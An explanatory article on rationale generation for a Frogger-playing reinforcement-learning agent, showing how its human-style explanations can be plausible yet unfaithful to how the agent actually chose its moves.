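# Plausible but unfaithful natural-language rationales for game-playing agents

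## What a rationale is, and the three things it can be true of

Rationale generation is a technique in explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make computer systems' decisions understandable to people. A *rationale* is a sentence that justifies a program's action as a person might, whether or not the program chose the action that way. The best-known examples come from researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Cornell University and the University of Kentucky, who between 2017 and 2019 built a system that generates rationales for *Frogger*, a 1981 arcade game in which the player steers a frog across a busy road and then over a river on floating logs.

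*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) includes this sample of its system's output, which accompanies a frog's single step up the screen in a video game: "The path in front of me was clear ..." A person playing the game could easily have said this. But the program that plays the frog has no representation of safety or of a "me". A separate program, the *rationale generator*, produced the sentence without access to how the player program chooses its moves.

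### How the agent picks a move

The program that plays is the *agent*. At each turn it receives a *state*, a record of the current situation in the game, and responds with a move: up, down, left, right or standing still. The rule that assigns a move to each state is its *policy*. The Frogger agent learned its policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by numerical rewards. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2017), from a sister project that used the same game, lists the rewards as 100 points for reaching the goal, minus 10 for dying, and minus 1 for any other move, which discourages delay.

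The particular method was tabular Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every move. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward that will follow if the agent makes move a in state s and plays as well as it can afterwards, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. All entries start at some arbitrary value, say 0. After each move the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

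new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest entry in the row for s′]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state in which the frog has landed, γ (between 0 and 1) sets how much future rewards count, and α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. Over many games, the correction carries the 100 points back from the goal, one row at a time, to states many moves away. To play, the agent finds the row for the current state and takes the move with the highest number, without deliberating.

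This kind of table needs a manageable number of rows, so the agent did not see the whole board. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) reports that a 7-by-7-square window around the frog was enough for the agent to play effectively.

The small table below uses the sister project's rewards and a γ of 0.9. The states and the entries are invented.

| State | Up | Down | Left | Right | Stay | Move |
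|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lane ahead clear, a car closing in from the left | 55.0 | 42.6 | −10.0 | 48.5 | 48.5 | Up |
| B: cars to the left and directly ahead | −10.0 | 37.4 | −10.0 | 48.5 | 42.6 | Right |
| C: same square as B, no cars nearby | 0.0 | 37.4 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 42.6 | Right |

In state A, moving up loses 1 point and leads to a state whose best entry is 62.2, so its value is −1 + 0.9 × 62.2 ≈ 55.0. That is the highest value in the row, so the frog goes up. Going up would also be the best move in state C, but its entry is still at the starting value of 0.0 because, in this invented history, the agent never tried it during training. Q-learning reaches the correct values only if the agent keeps trying every move in every state.

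The table contains no sentences. The descriptions in the left-hand column are for human readers; the agent has only a code for which object occupies which square. A literal account of the step up would therefore be only that Up had the highest entry in the row. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Riedl, 2019) gives a longer example, roughly that numerous trials in similar situations favoured the move, and notes that such descriptions can leave people unsatisfied.

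### Why the researchers gave up accuracy

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) introduced the term *AI rationalization* for producing an explanation of an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". They contrasted it with explanation, which they took to imply an accurate account of the underlying decision process. A rationalization has to resemble the reason a person in full control of the agent would most likely have given. It need not match the real process, though they still ask that it give "some amount of insight into what the agent is doing".

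Their justification was that humans often lack full conscious access to the reasons for what they do. When pressed, people produce a plausible reason on the spot, and listeners accept it anyway. Riedl says that nobody knows which neural activity led to a decision, so "we invent a story" that fits what we know about ourselves, and other people accept it as a story. The argument is that if this is good enough between humans, it should be good enough between a human and a machine.

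The 2017 paper describes several expected benefits of rationales. The first is accessibility, since readers need no technical background to understand a sentence in everyday English. Ehsan and Riedl explain that they chose a reinforcement-learning agent because lay people find such algorithms counter-intuitive, while the game is simple enough for them to have intuitions about it. The researchers also hoped for rapport, meaning that people would feel more satisfied with a system that communicates as humans do, more confident in it and more willing to use it. Their usual example was a non-expert working alongside a search-and-rescue robot. In Vice's *Scientists Created a Frogger Playing AI That Explains Its Decisions*, Riedl gave the example of a passenger who would like to ask a self-driving car why it changed lanes unexpectedly.

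The remaining benefit was speed. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that rationalization gives up "absolute accuracy for real-time response", and that anyone who needs a deeper account may have to add other explanation techniques. For a table-based agent, reading off five numbers takes no time, but turning them into something both accurate and readable is slow, and rationalization skips that step.

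The analogy with people is weak in one respect. A person who makes up a reason for her own move still draws on the memory, eyesight and goals that went into making it, and the invented story Riedl describes has to fit what she knows about herself. The Frogger generator has no such self-knowledge, because it is a separate network from the agent and learned from people's remarks about human players' moves. Quartz's *This AI translates its internal monologue for humans to understand* paraphrases Riedl as saying that the system predicts how humans would describe the situation, and gives the example of a sentence about looking forward to a hopping spot "to catch my breath". The agent was not looking forward to anything, but its situation was like one in which a human player had talked that way.

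By 2019, Ehsan and colleagues had replaced the term "rationalization" with "rationale generation". They argued that the new term signals that the agency lies with the human who receives and interprets the sentence, and that it avoids the suggestion of making excuses for a controversial act. Under their new definition, a rationale justifies an action by appealing to how a person would think about it. *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, a shorter and earlier paper by Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, states that rationales "do not reveal" the agent's true decision process. The 2019 paper has "do not necessarily reveal", though no change in the design justified the softer wording. The earlier paper also has the plainest description of what the generator does, which is to describe the thought process a human player would have if one were playing.

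### Scene, behaviour and computation

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper's example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness is an extra component, trained on textual explanations, that writes explanations of a model's decisions. The Frogger generator fits that description.

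A rationale is plausible if readers find it convincing, and more than one reason can be plausible for the same action. For the same step up, a second version of the generator, which received the whole board instead of only the frog's surroundings, produced a sentence about making sure that a truck would not hit the frog. Having a clear path and avoiding a truck are both good reasons for a frog to move up. People disagree about whether a rationale only needs to be convincing, and settling that requires knowing what else it could get right.

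A rationale can be true of the scene if it accurately describes the pertinent events in the game. Ehsan and colleagues called this *contextual accuracy*, and it was one of the qualities their raters cared about. Anyone can check it by looking at the screen, for example to see whether there is a car on the left when the rationale mentions one. The 2017 paper tested its output for accuracy only in this sense, by checking generated sentences against rules that tied sentences to states and moves.

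A rationale could also be right about the agent's behaviour. The word "so" in the opening sentence claims a connection: the frog moved because the path was clear. That has consequences for situations other than the one on the screen. Put a truck in the path, and the frog should do something else. *Behavioural accuracy* is the degree to which the reason in a rationale matches what the agent does when the situation changes in this way. One participant in the group's earlier study was already thinking along these lines, and marked down a rationale written by a human player on the ground that a car ahead did not by itself oblige the frog to move. The car was there. The participant doubted that it mattered. (The doubt concerned what the game required of the frog, which may differ from what a given agent does.)

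Finally, a rationale could be true of the computation, which is what makes it faithful. The table-based agent looks up a row of five numbers and compares them, and its computation also includes the training that set those numbers. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, because an explanation approximates the process and so loses information. They ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A sentence about cars might then be partly faithful if the cars had lowered the numbers that determined the move.

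Some methods in their survey test faithfulness through behaviour. In forward simulation, people see an input and its explanation, without access to the model, and try to predict the decision. In erasure, researchers delete the part of the input that an explanation marks as important and see whether the decision changes. Both are good tests, but how well an explanation predicts behaviour can differ from how accurately it describes the computation. "Up had the highest entry" is entirely faithful to the agent in state A, but a person without the table can't use it to predict what the frog will do next. A rule such as "go up whenever the lane ahead is clear" might match every move of another agent that never applies the rule and only looks up numbers.

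Ehsan and Riedl make one claim that sounds like faithfulness. They write that the version of the generator with the 7 by 7 window "accurately reflects what the agent is considering", because the agent has the same window. The shared window does prevent the generator from using a truck that the agent never saw, as the whole-board version can. But it doesn't show which visible objects affected the numbers in the agent's table, or how, because the generator receives the state and the move but nothing from the table. In the 2019 rating studies there was no table, since Ehsan and colleagues took the moves from human players and passed them to the generator.

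Another published sample can be true in one of the three senses and false in the other two. To explain a step to the right, the generator wrote "I had cars to the left and in front of me" and concluded that it needed to move right to avoid them. If the frog is in state B of the invented table, there are cars to the left and in front, so the sentence is contextually accurate. Removing the cars gives state C. Someone who believed the sentence would expect the frog to head straight up there, but it steps right again, so the sentence is false about behaviour. It is also false about computation, because the cars lowered the entries for Up and Left, which Right beats even in state C, so they did not change the choice.

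If only the 0.0 in state C were changed to 55.0, the value more training would have put there, the frog would go up once the cars had gone. The same sentence would then be right about the agent's behaviour. The generator cannot distinguish the two agents because its input in both cases is state B and the move Right.

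## Collecting players' explanations of their own moves

To train the Frogger generator, the researchers needed examples that paired a game state and a move with a human player's reason for the move. No such collection existed, so they built a small one in 2017 and a larger one, by a quite different procedure, for the 2018 and 2019 papers. They called both *think-aloud data*, meaning recordings of people saying what they are thinking, or why they acted, while they do a task.

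### Twelve players and a grammar

For the first collection, Ehsan and colleagues recruited 12 people on three continents, who filmed themselves playing Frogger while thinking aloud. Each player then uploaded the video to an online transcription service and matched their own words to particular moves. The researchers regarded this matching as a check on the data, since it was done by the person who had spoken. They collected 225 pairs of a move and an explanation, about 19 per player.

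The 225 pairs are very little data for training a neural network, so the researchers used them to write a grammar, a set of rules that produces synthetic sentences resembling the players' own. Each rule applies to a triple (s₁, a, s₂), where s₁ is the state before the move, a is the move and s₂ is the state after it. A state consists of the frog's coordinates and the current layout of the board. To take an invented example, if a player had explained a step up by saying that the lane was clear, a rule could attach that remark, in several wordings, to every triple in which the frog moves up into an empty lane. The researchers ran the grammar over every possible triple in the game, then duplicated examples until each rule had 1,000 in the training set.

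Because the researchers knew which grammar rule belonged to which triple, they could mark a generated sentence right or wrong. They point out that crowdsourced sentences alone would not have allowed this. In 2018 they said they had abandoned the grammar because writing one took too much labour.

The method had another drawback, which the researchers do not discuss. A player made a remark once, about one move, and the researchers decided which other situations it would fit. Because every rule got 1,000 examples, a reason that most players gave counted no more than one that a single player gave. And "every possible triple" must include many moves that none of the 12 players made, so some of the synthetic reasons justify moves that nobody had explained.

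### Sixty crowdworkers and a paused game

The second collection used a modified version of Frogger that recorded explanations as people played. Ehsan and colleagues first gave players a tutorial on playing the game, explaining moves and correcting explanations. During play, the game paused for 10 seconds after every move, though players could take more or less time. In each pause, the software turned on the player's microphone and prompted them to explain the move. A speech-recognition program transcribed the answer, and the player could edit the text immediately.

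In a trial run with 14 people, the researchers noticed that players often repeated a move for the same reason, so they added a "redo" button that attached the previous explanation to the new move. After the game, players watched a replay of each move next to its explanation and could edit the text a second time.

Ehsan and colleagues recruited 60 people through the crowdwork service TurkPrime and collected more than 2,000 samples from them. Sessions averaged about 36 minutes, including the tutorial and review, or roughly one explained move per minute. The researchers do not report how many samples came from the redo button, which pairs an old sentence with a new state.

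This time the researchers trained the network directly on the players' sentences, without using a grammar or cleaning the text themselves. This kept the variety of real speech and saved them from writing rules, but it left them with no known correct answers to check the output against, so they had to rely on human raters.

Some errors probably got through the editing as well. In one sample of the trained generator's output, the frog plans to jump off "if the law goes to the right of the screen". "Law" is most likely a speech-recognition error for "log". If so, the error survived both rounds of editing often enough for the network to learn it.

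Pausing the game after each move solved the problem of matching words to moves, because each recording followed a single move. In 2017, players had talked as they played and had to work out afterwards which words went with which move. But pausing also changed the game. Frogger is hard because the traffic keeps moving, and a player who can stop for ten seconds after every hop has time to look around and plan the next one. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits games with natural break points, and they leave open how to collect explanations in continuous play without intruding on the player.

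Asking players to talk during a live game has the opposite weakness, because a good Frogger player may have almost nothing to say. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argued that the intermediate steps of a highly practised skill don't pass through short-term memory, so people have little to report, and predicted that think-aloud records of such tasks would be sketchy.

In both collections, players explained their own moves, though Ehsan and Riedl's later summary, in which participants "observed an action and then explained it", would describe people watching someone else play equally well. The researchers could instead have shown people recordings of someone else's game, as other groups later did with driving and chess. Onlookers don't disturb the play and can explain any recording, including one of the agent, but they lack the player's own knowledge of what she was trying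 to do. How useful that knowledge is depends on how well people know the causes of their own choices.

### Do players know why they moved?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people know much less about why they act as they do than they suppose. In one study, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

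Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging which of the things in front of them would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they decided. People base this judgement on theories they share with others in their culture. For example, the knit or weave is a more plausible reason for liking a pair of stockings than its place on the table.

If this is right, an onlooker with the same theories should explain a choice as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea with a fictitious job application, in an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson report. The experiment varied five details, such as whether the applicant was physically attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Women who read the application judged the applicant on four qualities and then estimated how much each detail had influenced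 them. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would influence a judgement. The two sets of answers were very similar, with correlations between .77 and .99, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Both groups were almost exactly right about judgements of intelligence, where the readers' reports correlated at .94 with the measured effects and the outsiders' guesses at .98. But the readers' reports had little relation to the real effects on how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed (−.31, .14 and .11), and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate.

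Nisbett and Wilson therefore expected reports to be accurate when the real influence is conspicuous and plausible, when it has few plausible rivals, and especially when explicit rules connect a situation with a response. One of their examples is a card player who says she played a trump because she had no cards in the suit that was led. Much of Frogger is similar, because a car in the next lane is hard to miss and players know that cars kill the frog. For many moves the player's reason is probably correct, though an onlooker who knew the game could have given the same reason.

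A player's stated reason is harder to trust when several moves would have been safe. A player who habitually steps right may find cars to her left and in front of her, step right, and sincerely cite the cars, even though she would have gone right without them. Her explanation is then unfaithful in the same way as the generator's explanation of the invented agent, which steps right whether or not there are cars.

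The evidence against self-knowledge has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson listed themselves. For instance, the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues more harshly that the review of earlier research was selective, that subjects' reactions to cues about the experimenters' expectations could undermine the data, and that the similarity between subjects and observers confounds the test. The last point seems right, because two people can give the same true answer when one remembers it and the other guesses. Other critics reanalysed the job-application data and found clear evidence that readers did have some access to the reasons for their judgements.

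Nisbett and Wilson also did not claim that people could never report accurately on their own thinking. They wrote that showing this would require experimenters to interrupt a mental process as it happened, or to alert people in advance to watch their own thinking. The Frogger players had warning, but the game interrupted them only after they had made their choice. Nisbett and Wilson also granted that people have private knowledge of what they are attending to and what they intend. A player heading for the third log knows that she is, while an onlooker has to infer it. This private knowledge is the best reason to ask the player, but it covers only part of what goes into a move.

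### Voicing a thought and giving a reason

Ericsson and Simon accepted that people often misreport their reasons, but they put much of the blame on the questions. When experimenters ask about something that a person never attended to, the person has to infer an answer instead of remembering one. Ericsson and Simon sorted verbal reports by the extra mental work they require:

- At Level 1, people say aloud what they already have in mind in the form of words, such as the digits in a sum.
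- At Level 2, they put into words something that they hold in another form, such as an image.
- At Level 3, they select, infer or make up information that they would not otherwise have attended to.

Thinking aloud in the strict sense belongs to Levels 1 and 2. A request for reasons usually belongs to Level 3, because people can act without thinking of a reason. Ericsson and Simon observe that think-aloud records generally contain no motives or reasons when experimenters don't ask for them.

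*Assessing Metacognitive Regulation during Problem Solving* gives a good example of a neutral request. The experimenters told participants to say whatever they were naturally thinking, without "extra thinking, different thinking, or filtering". A Frogger player given that instruction might produce fragments such as "truck, gap, go". Neutral recording also works online. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, researchers had people think aloud, in person and online, while answering trick questions, and saw no disruption of performance compared with a control group.

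The Frogger players were instead asked to explain the move they had just made. The timing was good, because Ericsson and Simon expected people to retain some of what they had attended to if asked immediately. But the question called for a justification, so even a player who had hopped without thinking had to come up with one. The later review let players improve their justifications minutes after the event, and Nisbett and Wilson predicted that explanations would become more stereotyped as time passed.

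These choices suited the researchers' stated goal, which was for players to give "natural rationales for their actions". A neutral instruction would have produced very few. Nisbett and Wilson thought that reports of this kind might have little value except for studying verbal explanations themselves, but the Frogger team needed those explanations. The name "think-aloud" is misleading, though, because it suggests a record of thoughts. Neither Frogger paper cites Nisbett and Wilson or Ericsson and Simon.

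Asking people for reasons can also change the behaviour they are explaining. Ericsson and Simon review experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In one of these, by Gagné and Smith, people who had to state a reason for each move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves than people who gave no reasons, and they did much better on a harder puzzle afterwards.

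Wilder and Harvey found that people who stated their reasons only to themselves also improved, which suggests that having to find a reason matters more than speaking. In a third study, the experimenters gave the instruction only once, and it had no effect on the practice puzzle. Ericsson and Simon suspect that people ignore such an instruction unless someone monitors them. The Frogger software repeated its request after every move.

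Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it in silence. Simply thinking aloud made practically no difference to performance (r = −.03, where 0 means no effect). Describing or explaining one's thoughts and actions improved performance, and all the procedures tended to make people slower. Ericsson was testing his own theory, and *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* mentions some evidence that the effect of thinking aloud depends on the task.

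Ehsan and colleagues report no comparison with silent play, so the prompts' effect on the Frogger players' moves is unknown. The players probably played more deliberately than usual. This may have made their explanations more faithful, since a player who knows she must justify her next hop may pick one she can justify. Her reason would then be a real cause of the move, but the move would be less typical of how people play when they aren't asked to explain.

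### The agent is not the player

Even if a player explained her own moves with perfect insight, the generator would be attaching her kind of reason to the move of an agent that may have chosen it quite differently. Ehsan and colleagues themselves noted in 2017 that conventional learning algorithms do not learn to play Frogger as humans do.

Some human reasons do not apply to the agent. For a step to the right, the whole-board version of the generator produced the explanation that the frog wanted to be more centred to have "more time to react if a car comes from either side". This is a sensible reason for human players, who need time to react, but the agent chooses its moves by looking up a row in a table, and a central position gives it no extra time to do so.

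The players could also see the whole screen when they explained their moves, so even the version of the generator limited to the agent's small window learned from explanations that could refer to things outside it. If a player said she was waiting for a log on the far side of the river, her sentence became a training example for a network whose input did not include that log.

Borrowed reasons can do the most harm when they are used to explain the agent's odd moves. Players in the second corpus gave reasons only for moves they chose to make, and people seldom turn away from an open lane without some purpose. In state C of the invented table, the agent turns away from an open lane because it never tried going up from there in training. The closest human examples would come from players who stepped sideways to line up with a log or to get away from the edge. A rationale modelled on theirs would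 present a gap in the agent's training as a deliberate choice.

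## Training a network to turn moves into reasons

A translation program learns from pairs of sentences, such as an English sentence and its French version. Ehsan and colleagues (2017) had similar pairs, each made up of a game state and move and a player's explanation. They treated the state and move as a sentence in a "machine language" and trained a translation network to turn it into English.

### How the network writes a sentence

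The network is an *encoder-decoder*, a common design for machine translation at the time. The Frogger team built on the version in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015).

The encoder processes the input one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of a few hundred numbers, called its *hidden state* (unrelated to the state of the game), and recalculates the whole list after each symbol from the old list and the new symbol. A network that feeds its last result into its next step like this is a *recurrent neural network*. The decoder is another recurrent network, which produces the English sentence one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the input and the words so far, and a likely word is added to the sentence. This repeats until the decoder produces an end marker.

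In the simplest design, the decoder receives only the encoder's final list of numbers, so that list has to hold everything about the input. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck, and found that such a network translated much worse as sentences grew longer. They added *attention*, in which the network keeps the encoder's hidden states from every position in the input. Before each new word, it scores how relevant each position is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and gives the decoder the weighted average of the hidden states. In an invented example, when the decoder is about to produce the word "clear", the square ahead of the frog might have a weight of 0.8, with the other 0.2 spread over the rest of the board. With attention, translation quality held up even for sentences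 of 50 words or more. The Frogger team added attention because a board written out as a string of symbols is also long.

Training uses the probability of the whole sentence, which is a product:

p(sentence | input) = p(word 1 | input) × p(word 2 | word 1, input) × p(word 3 | words 1 and 2, input) × …

Training adjusts the network to minimize the sum of −log p over all the words in the players' sentences, where p is the probability the network gave to the word the player actually used next. The penalty for a word is 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 4.6 if p is 0.01. The penalty depends only on how well the network predicts the player's words, and has no term for whether a sentence is true of the board or of the agent.

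Turning moves into reasons differs from translation in an important way. A French sentence already contains the meaning that its English version has to express, so the likely translations are mostly different wordings of one meaning. A state and a move record where everything was and what the frog did, but not why. Ehsan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they treated the two sides of each pair "as equivalent", but the player's sentence also contains a reason, which is everything after the word "because". The network has to supply that reason from its training data, and the likely outputs for one input can be entirely different reasons.

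The generator's attention weights don't reveal the agent's reasons for a move. Bahdanau and colleagues display their weights as a grid, which shows how much each source word contributed to each word of the translation. A similar grid for Frogger would show only which squares most influenced the word "clear" in the generator's sentence. The agent had already moved, using a table that doesn't involve these weights.

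### What goes into the network

Ehsan and colleagues reported in 2018 that the later system's input was a string of 261 symbols. Most of them stand for the squares of the board, with a symbol for each type of object. The string also contains the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left. The paper gives only one input length, but a 7-by-7 window has just 49 squares, so the small-window version presumably had padding. The decoder's vocabulary had 1,104 words.

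The function that the network learns is therefore

p(sentence | state, move)

or, in words, how likely a player who had made this move in this state would be to explain it with this sentence. Three things are missing from it:

- The Q-values, which are the numbers in the agent's table.
- The rejected moves. In state A of the invented table, someone who asks why the frog went up instead of right is asking about the gap between 55.0 and 48.5. The generator's input contains the move that the frog made and nothing about how close the others came.
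- The policy, which determines what the agent would do in every other state. The generator gets one state and one move at a time.

The generator will also explain any move it is given. If the input were state A and the move Left, which would put the frog under a car, it would still produce a sentence, because its only task is to produce words that fit the input. Few players would have explained such a move, so the sentence would probably resemble their reasons for sensible moves to the left.

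In the 2019 paper, Ehsan and colleagues present the missing information as an advantage. Their technique is "agnostic to the type of agent or how it is trained", provided that the agent's states and moves can be written as symbols. This is convenient because the same generator could work for a neural network, a hand-written program or a person. However, its rationales cannot reflect any difference between two agents that make the same move.

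The 2017 paper describes translating "the internal data structures of a reinforcement learning agent", and the 2019 paper describes translating an agent's "internal state and action data representations". In these papers, "internal state" means the state of the game in the format the agent uses, which is coordinates and a grid of symbols. It is internal only in the sense that a player looking at the screen sees pictures instead of codes. A reader could easily take the phrase to mean something like a train of thought, which is also what the Quartz headline about an "internal monologue" suggests.

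In the sister project, Harrison and colleagues trained their network in the opposite direction, from a sentence to the state and move it describes. When their agent is learning on a new map, the system finds the training sentence that best fits the current state and uses it to compute a probability for each move. It then multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the agent's Q-values and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if the probabilities of up and right are 0.5 each based on the Q-values, and 0.8 and 0.2 based on the sentence, the agent goes up with probability 0.8. A sentence can therefore be part of the cause of a move, although its influence fades as the agent gains experience. However, Harrison and colleagues wanted faster learning, and their system doesn't explain anything to a user. In the rationale generator, the sentence comes after the move and has no effect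 on it.

### The networks of 2017 and 2018–19

The team built two generations of the network, one for each of its collections of players' explanations.

| | 2017 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Training sentences | Synthetic, from a grammar | Players' own |
| Input | State, move and next state | State, move, position and lives left |
| Type of recurrent unit | LSTM | GRU |
| Size of hidden state | 300 | 256 |
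| Passes through the training data | 50 | 100 |
| Deliberate noise | 30% of map rows blanked | 20% of squares replaced (complete-view only) |

LSTMs and GRUs are recurrent units that control how much of the old hidden state to keep at each step. GRUs are simpler and have fewer parameters to fit. The Frogger team chose GRUs for the later network because it had little training data, about 2,000 explained moves. Luong and colleagues, by comparison, trained their translation system on 4.5 million pairs of sentences.

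The 2017 network received the states before and after each move. The later state makes the move easier to explain because it shows whether the frog survived, but it also gives the network information that the agent didn't have when it chose. The agent's table reflects the results of earlier moves, but not the result of the move it is about to make.

For each training example, the researchers blanked a random 30% of the map's rows in both states to keep the network from simply memorising particular boards. The blanked rows must sometimes have included the lane the sentence was about, which would have unintentionally trained the network to comment on lanes it could not see.

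Ehsan and Riedl later wrote that the 2017 generator had a 7-by-7 window, but according to the 2017 paper, each state included the full map. The later work definitely used the small window, in one of the two versions of the generator that the team trained. The *focused-view* generator receives only the 7-by-7 window around the frog. The *complete-view* generator receives the whole board, and during training each square had a 20% chance of being a dummy value. The researchers added this noise to discourage the network from relying on accidental patterns and to make it consider every part of the screen.

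In 2019, Ehsan and colleagues treated it as an open question whether the generator should use the same information as the agent or more. They said they varied the input to produce different *styles* of rationale, although matching the agent's information might seem like a step towards faithfulness. They expected the focused-view generator to give short, local reasons and the complete-view generator to give longer ones that showed planning. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledged that they expected the complete-view generator to draw on information "that the algorithm is not considering".

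The 2019 paper prints pairs of sentences for the same moves. In the table below, text in quotation marks is the generators' exact wording, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Move | Focused-view | Complete-view |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "I had cars to the left and in front of me", so it had to move right to avoid them | "I moved right to be more centered", which leaves more time to react to a car from either side |
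| Up | "The path in front of me was clear", so moving forward was safe | "I moved forward making sure that the truck won't hit me" |
| Left | "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." | "the logs and top or not going to reach me in time", so it will jump off "if the law goes to the right" |
| Down | "I had to move back so that I do not fall off." | "the middle log was not going to come in time", and it must check that "the laws are aligned" before jumping all three |

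The complete-view sentences sound more thoughtful. They mention timing, future dangers and a sequence of jumps. The researchers produced this difference by changing the generator's input and its training noise, so the frog seemed to plan better even though the player program didn't have to change. Because they changed the input and the noise at the same time, it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the larger view.

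The paired reasons also differ in more than detail. For the step to the left, the focused-view reason is that a log to the left is worth reaching, which suggests that the frog would go left even if the logs above were on time. The complete-view reason suggests that it would not. At most one of these reasons can be right about a given agent, but both are equally fluent.

### The 2017 accuracy test

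The grammar that generated the 2017 training sentences also provided the correct answers for an accuracy test. For each rule, the researchers held 20% of the situations (a state, a move and the next state) out of training. The trained network wrote a sentence for each held-out situation, and the researchers checked whether the sentence belonged to the right rule.

A generated sentence rarely matches a grammar sentence word for word, so they used a similarity score called BLEU, which researchers originally developed for machine translation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula. With runs of up to four words, which is the usual choice, it is

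BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the generated sentence that also occur in the reference sentence, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on. BP penalizes sentences shorter than the reference and equals 1 when the lengths are the same.

The researchers compared each generated sentence with every sentence the grammar could produce and assigned it the rule behind the closest match. The sentence counted as correct if that rule was the right one for the situation. If a sentence fitted several rules, only one had to be correct. If no grammar sentence scored above 0.7, the generated sentence counted as wrong.

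Suppose that the grammar contains "I moved up because the lane ahead was clear". If the network's sentence ends in "blocked" instead of "clear", it shares 8 of 9 words, 7 of 8 pairs, 6 of 7 triples and 5 of 6 runs of four, which gives a BLEU score of about 0.86. If the network instead replaces "lane" with "road", the matches drop to 8 of 9, 6 of 8, 4 of 7 and 2 of 6, and the score is about 0.60. Under this measure, the harmless synonym fails and the sentence with the opposite meaning passes, unless the grammar contains a closer match for either.

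Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, reviewed 284 correlations from 34 papers and concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU to diagnose problems in translation systems, but not to evaluate tasks outside translation or judge individual texts. The Frogger test used it in both of these unsupported ways. Even translation researchers have become more sceptical of BLEU-style scores. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a 2022 comparison of translation metrics found that word-overlap scores correlate poorly with human ratings. However, the Frogger team mainly needed BLEU to find the nearest sentence in a closed list they had written themselves, which is much easier than grading prose.

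The researchers trained a separate network for each of three maps with different densities of cars and logs. They compared each network with two baselines. One picked a random sentence from the grammar, and the other always used that map's most common rule.

| Map | Network | Commonest rule | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% obstacles | 0.777 | 0.168 | 0.00 |
| 50% obstacles | 0.687 | 0.204 | 0.00 |
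| 75% obstacles | 0.80 | 0.178 | 0.00 |

The network clearly learned a lot about which remark goes with which situation. It did less well on unfamiliar maps. The network from the 25% map scored only 0.124 on the 50% map and 0.159 on the 75% map, and the researchers suggested that it had seen too few obstacles to learn from. The networks from the 50% and 75% maps scored 0.453 and 0.442 on the 25% map, and 0.674 and 0.732 on each other's. (These figures follow the paper's text. Its table of results has the training and testing maps the other way round.)

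The network learned the grammar, though, and the 2017 paper describes its role as "learning to reproduce this grammar". The test situations came from the grammar's list of possible moves, not from games that the agent had played, so replacing the agent with a program that moved at random would not have changed any number in the table. A perfect score of 1.0 would have meant that the network matched the researchers' summary of human explanations, but it would have given no information about why the agent moved.

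Ehsan and Riedl meant this kind of accuracy when they wrote in 2020 that the first phase had produced "accurate rationales". Even as a measure of contextual accuracy it is rough, because a good reason from a different rule counts as an error. Sentences about avoiding a car and about staying in the centre may both suit the same step to the right, but a sentence counts as correct only if it matches the rule the researchers assigned.

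### Garbled words, absent objects and plans nobody made

On the 50% map, the 2017 network was wrong nearly a third of the time. The score doesn't distinguish a garbled sentence from a fluent one that gives the wrong reason. The later papers don't give an error rate, but their samples and the raters' comments show several kinds of failure, some much easier to notice than others.

Garbled words are the easiest errors to spot, because a reader can notice them without looking at the game. Besides "law" for "log", the complete-view sample for the step left has "the logs and top or not going to reach me", which was probably "the logs on top are not going to reach me". Such errors do little damage to a reader's understanding of the agent, since they are obvious and usually easy to correct.

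Some rationales described things that were not there. One rater in the 2019 study complained that some sentences, including focused-view ones, "refer to an object not present or wrong time sequence". Such errors are *hallucinations*, statements in generated text that are false or have no basis in the input. They are unsurprising in the focused-view network because it learned from players who could see beyond its window. If its rationale includes a log that is not in its input, there may or may not be one on the screen. A reader can catch the false cases by checking the sentence against the picture, but cannot tell whether a correct sentence was a lucky guess or based on the input.

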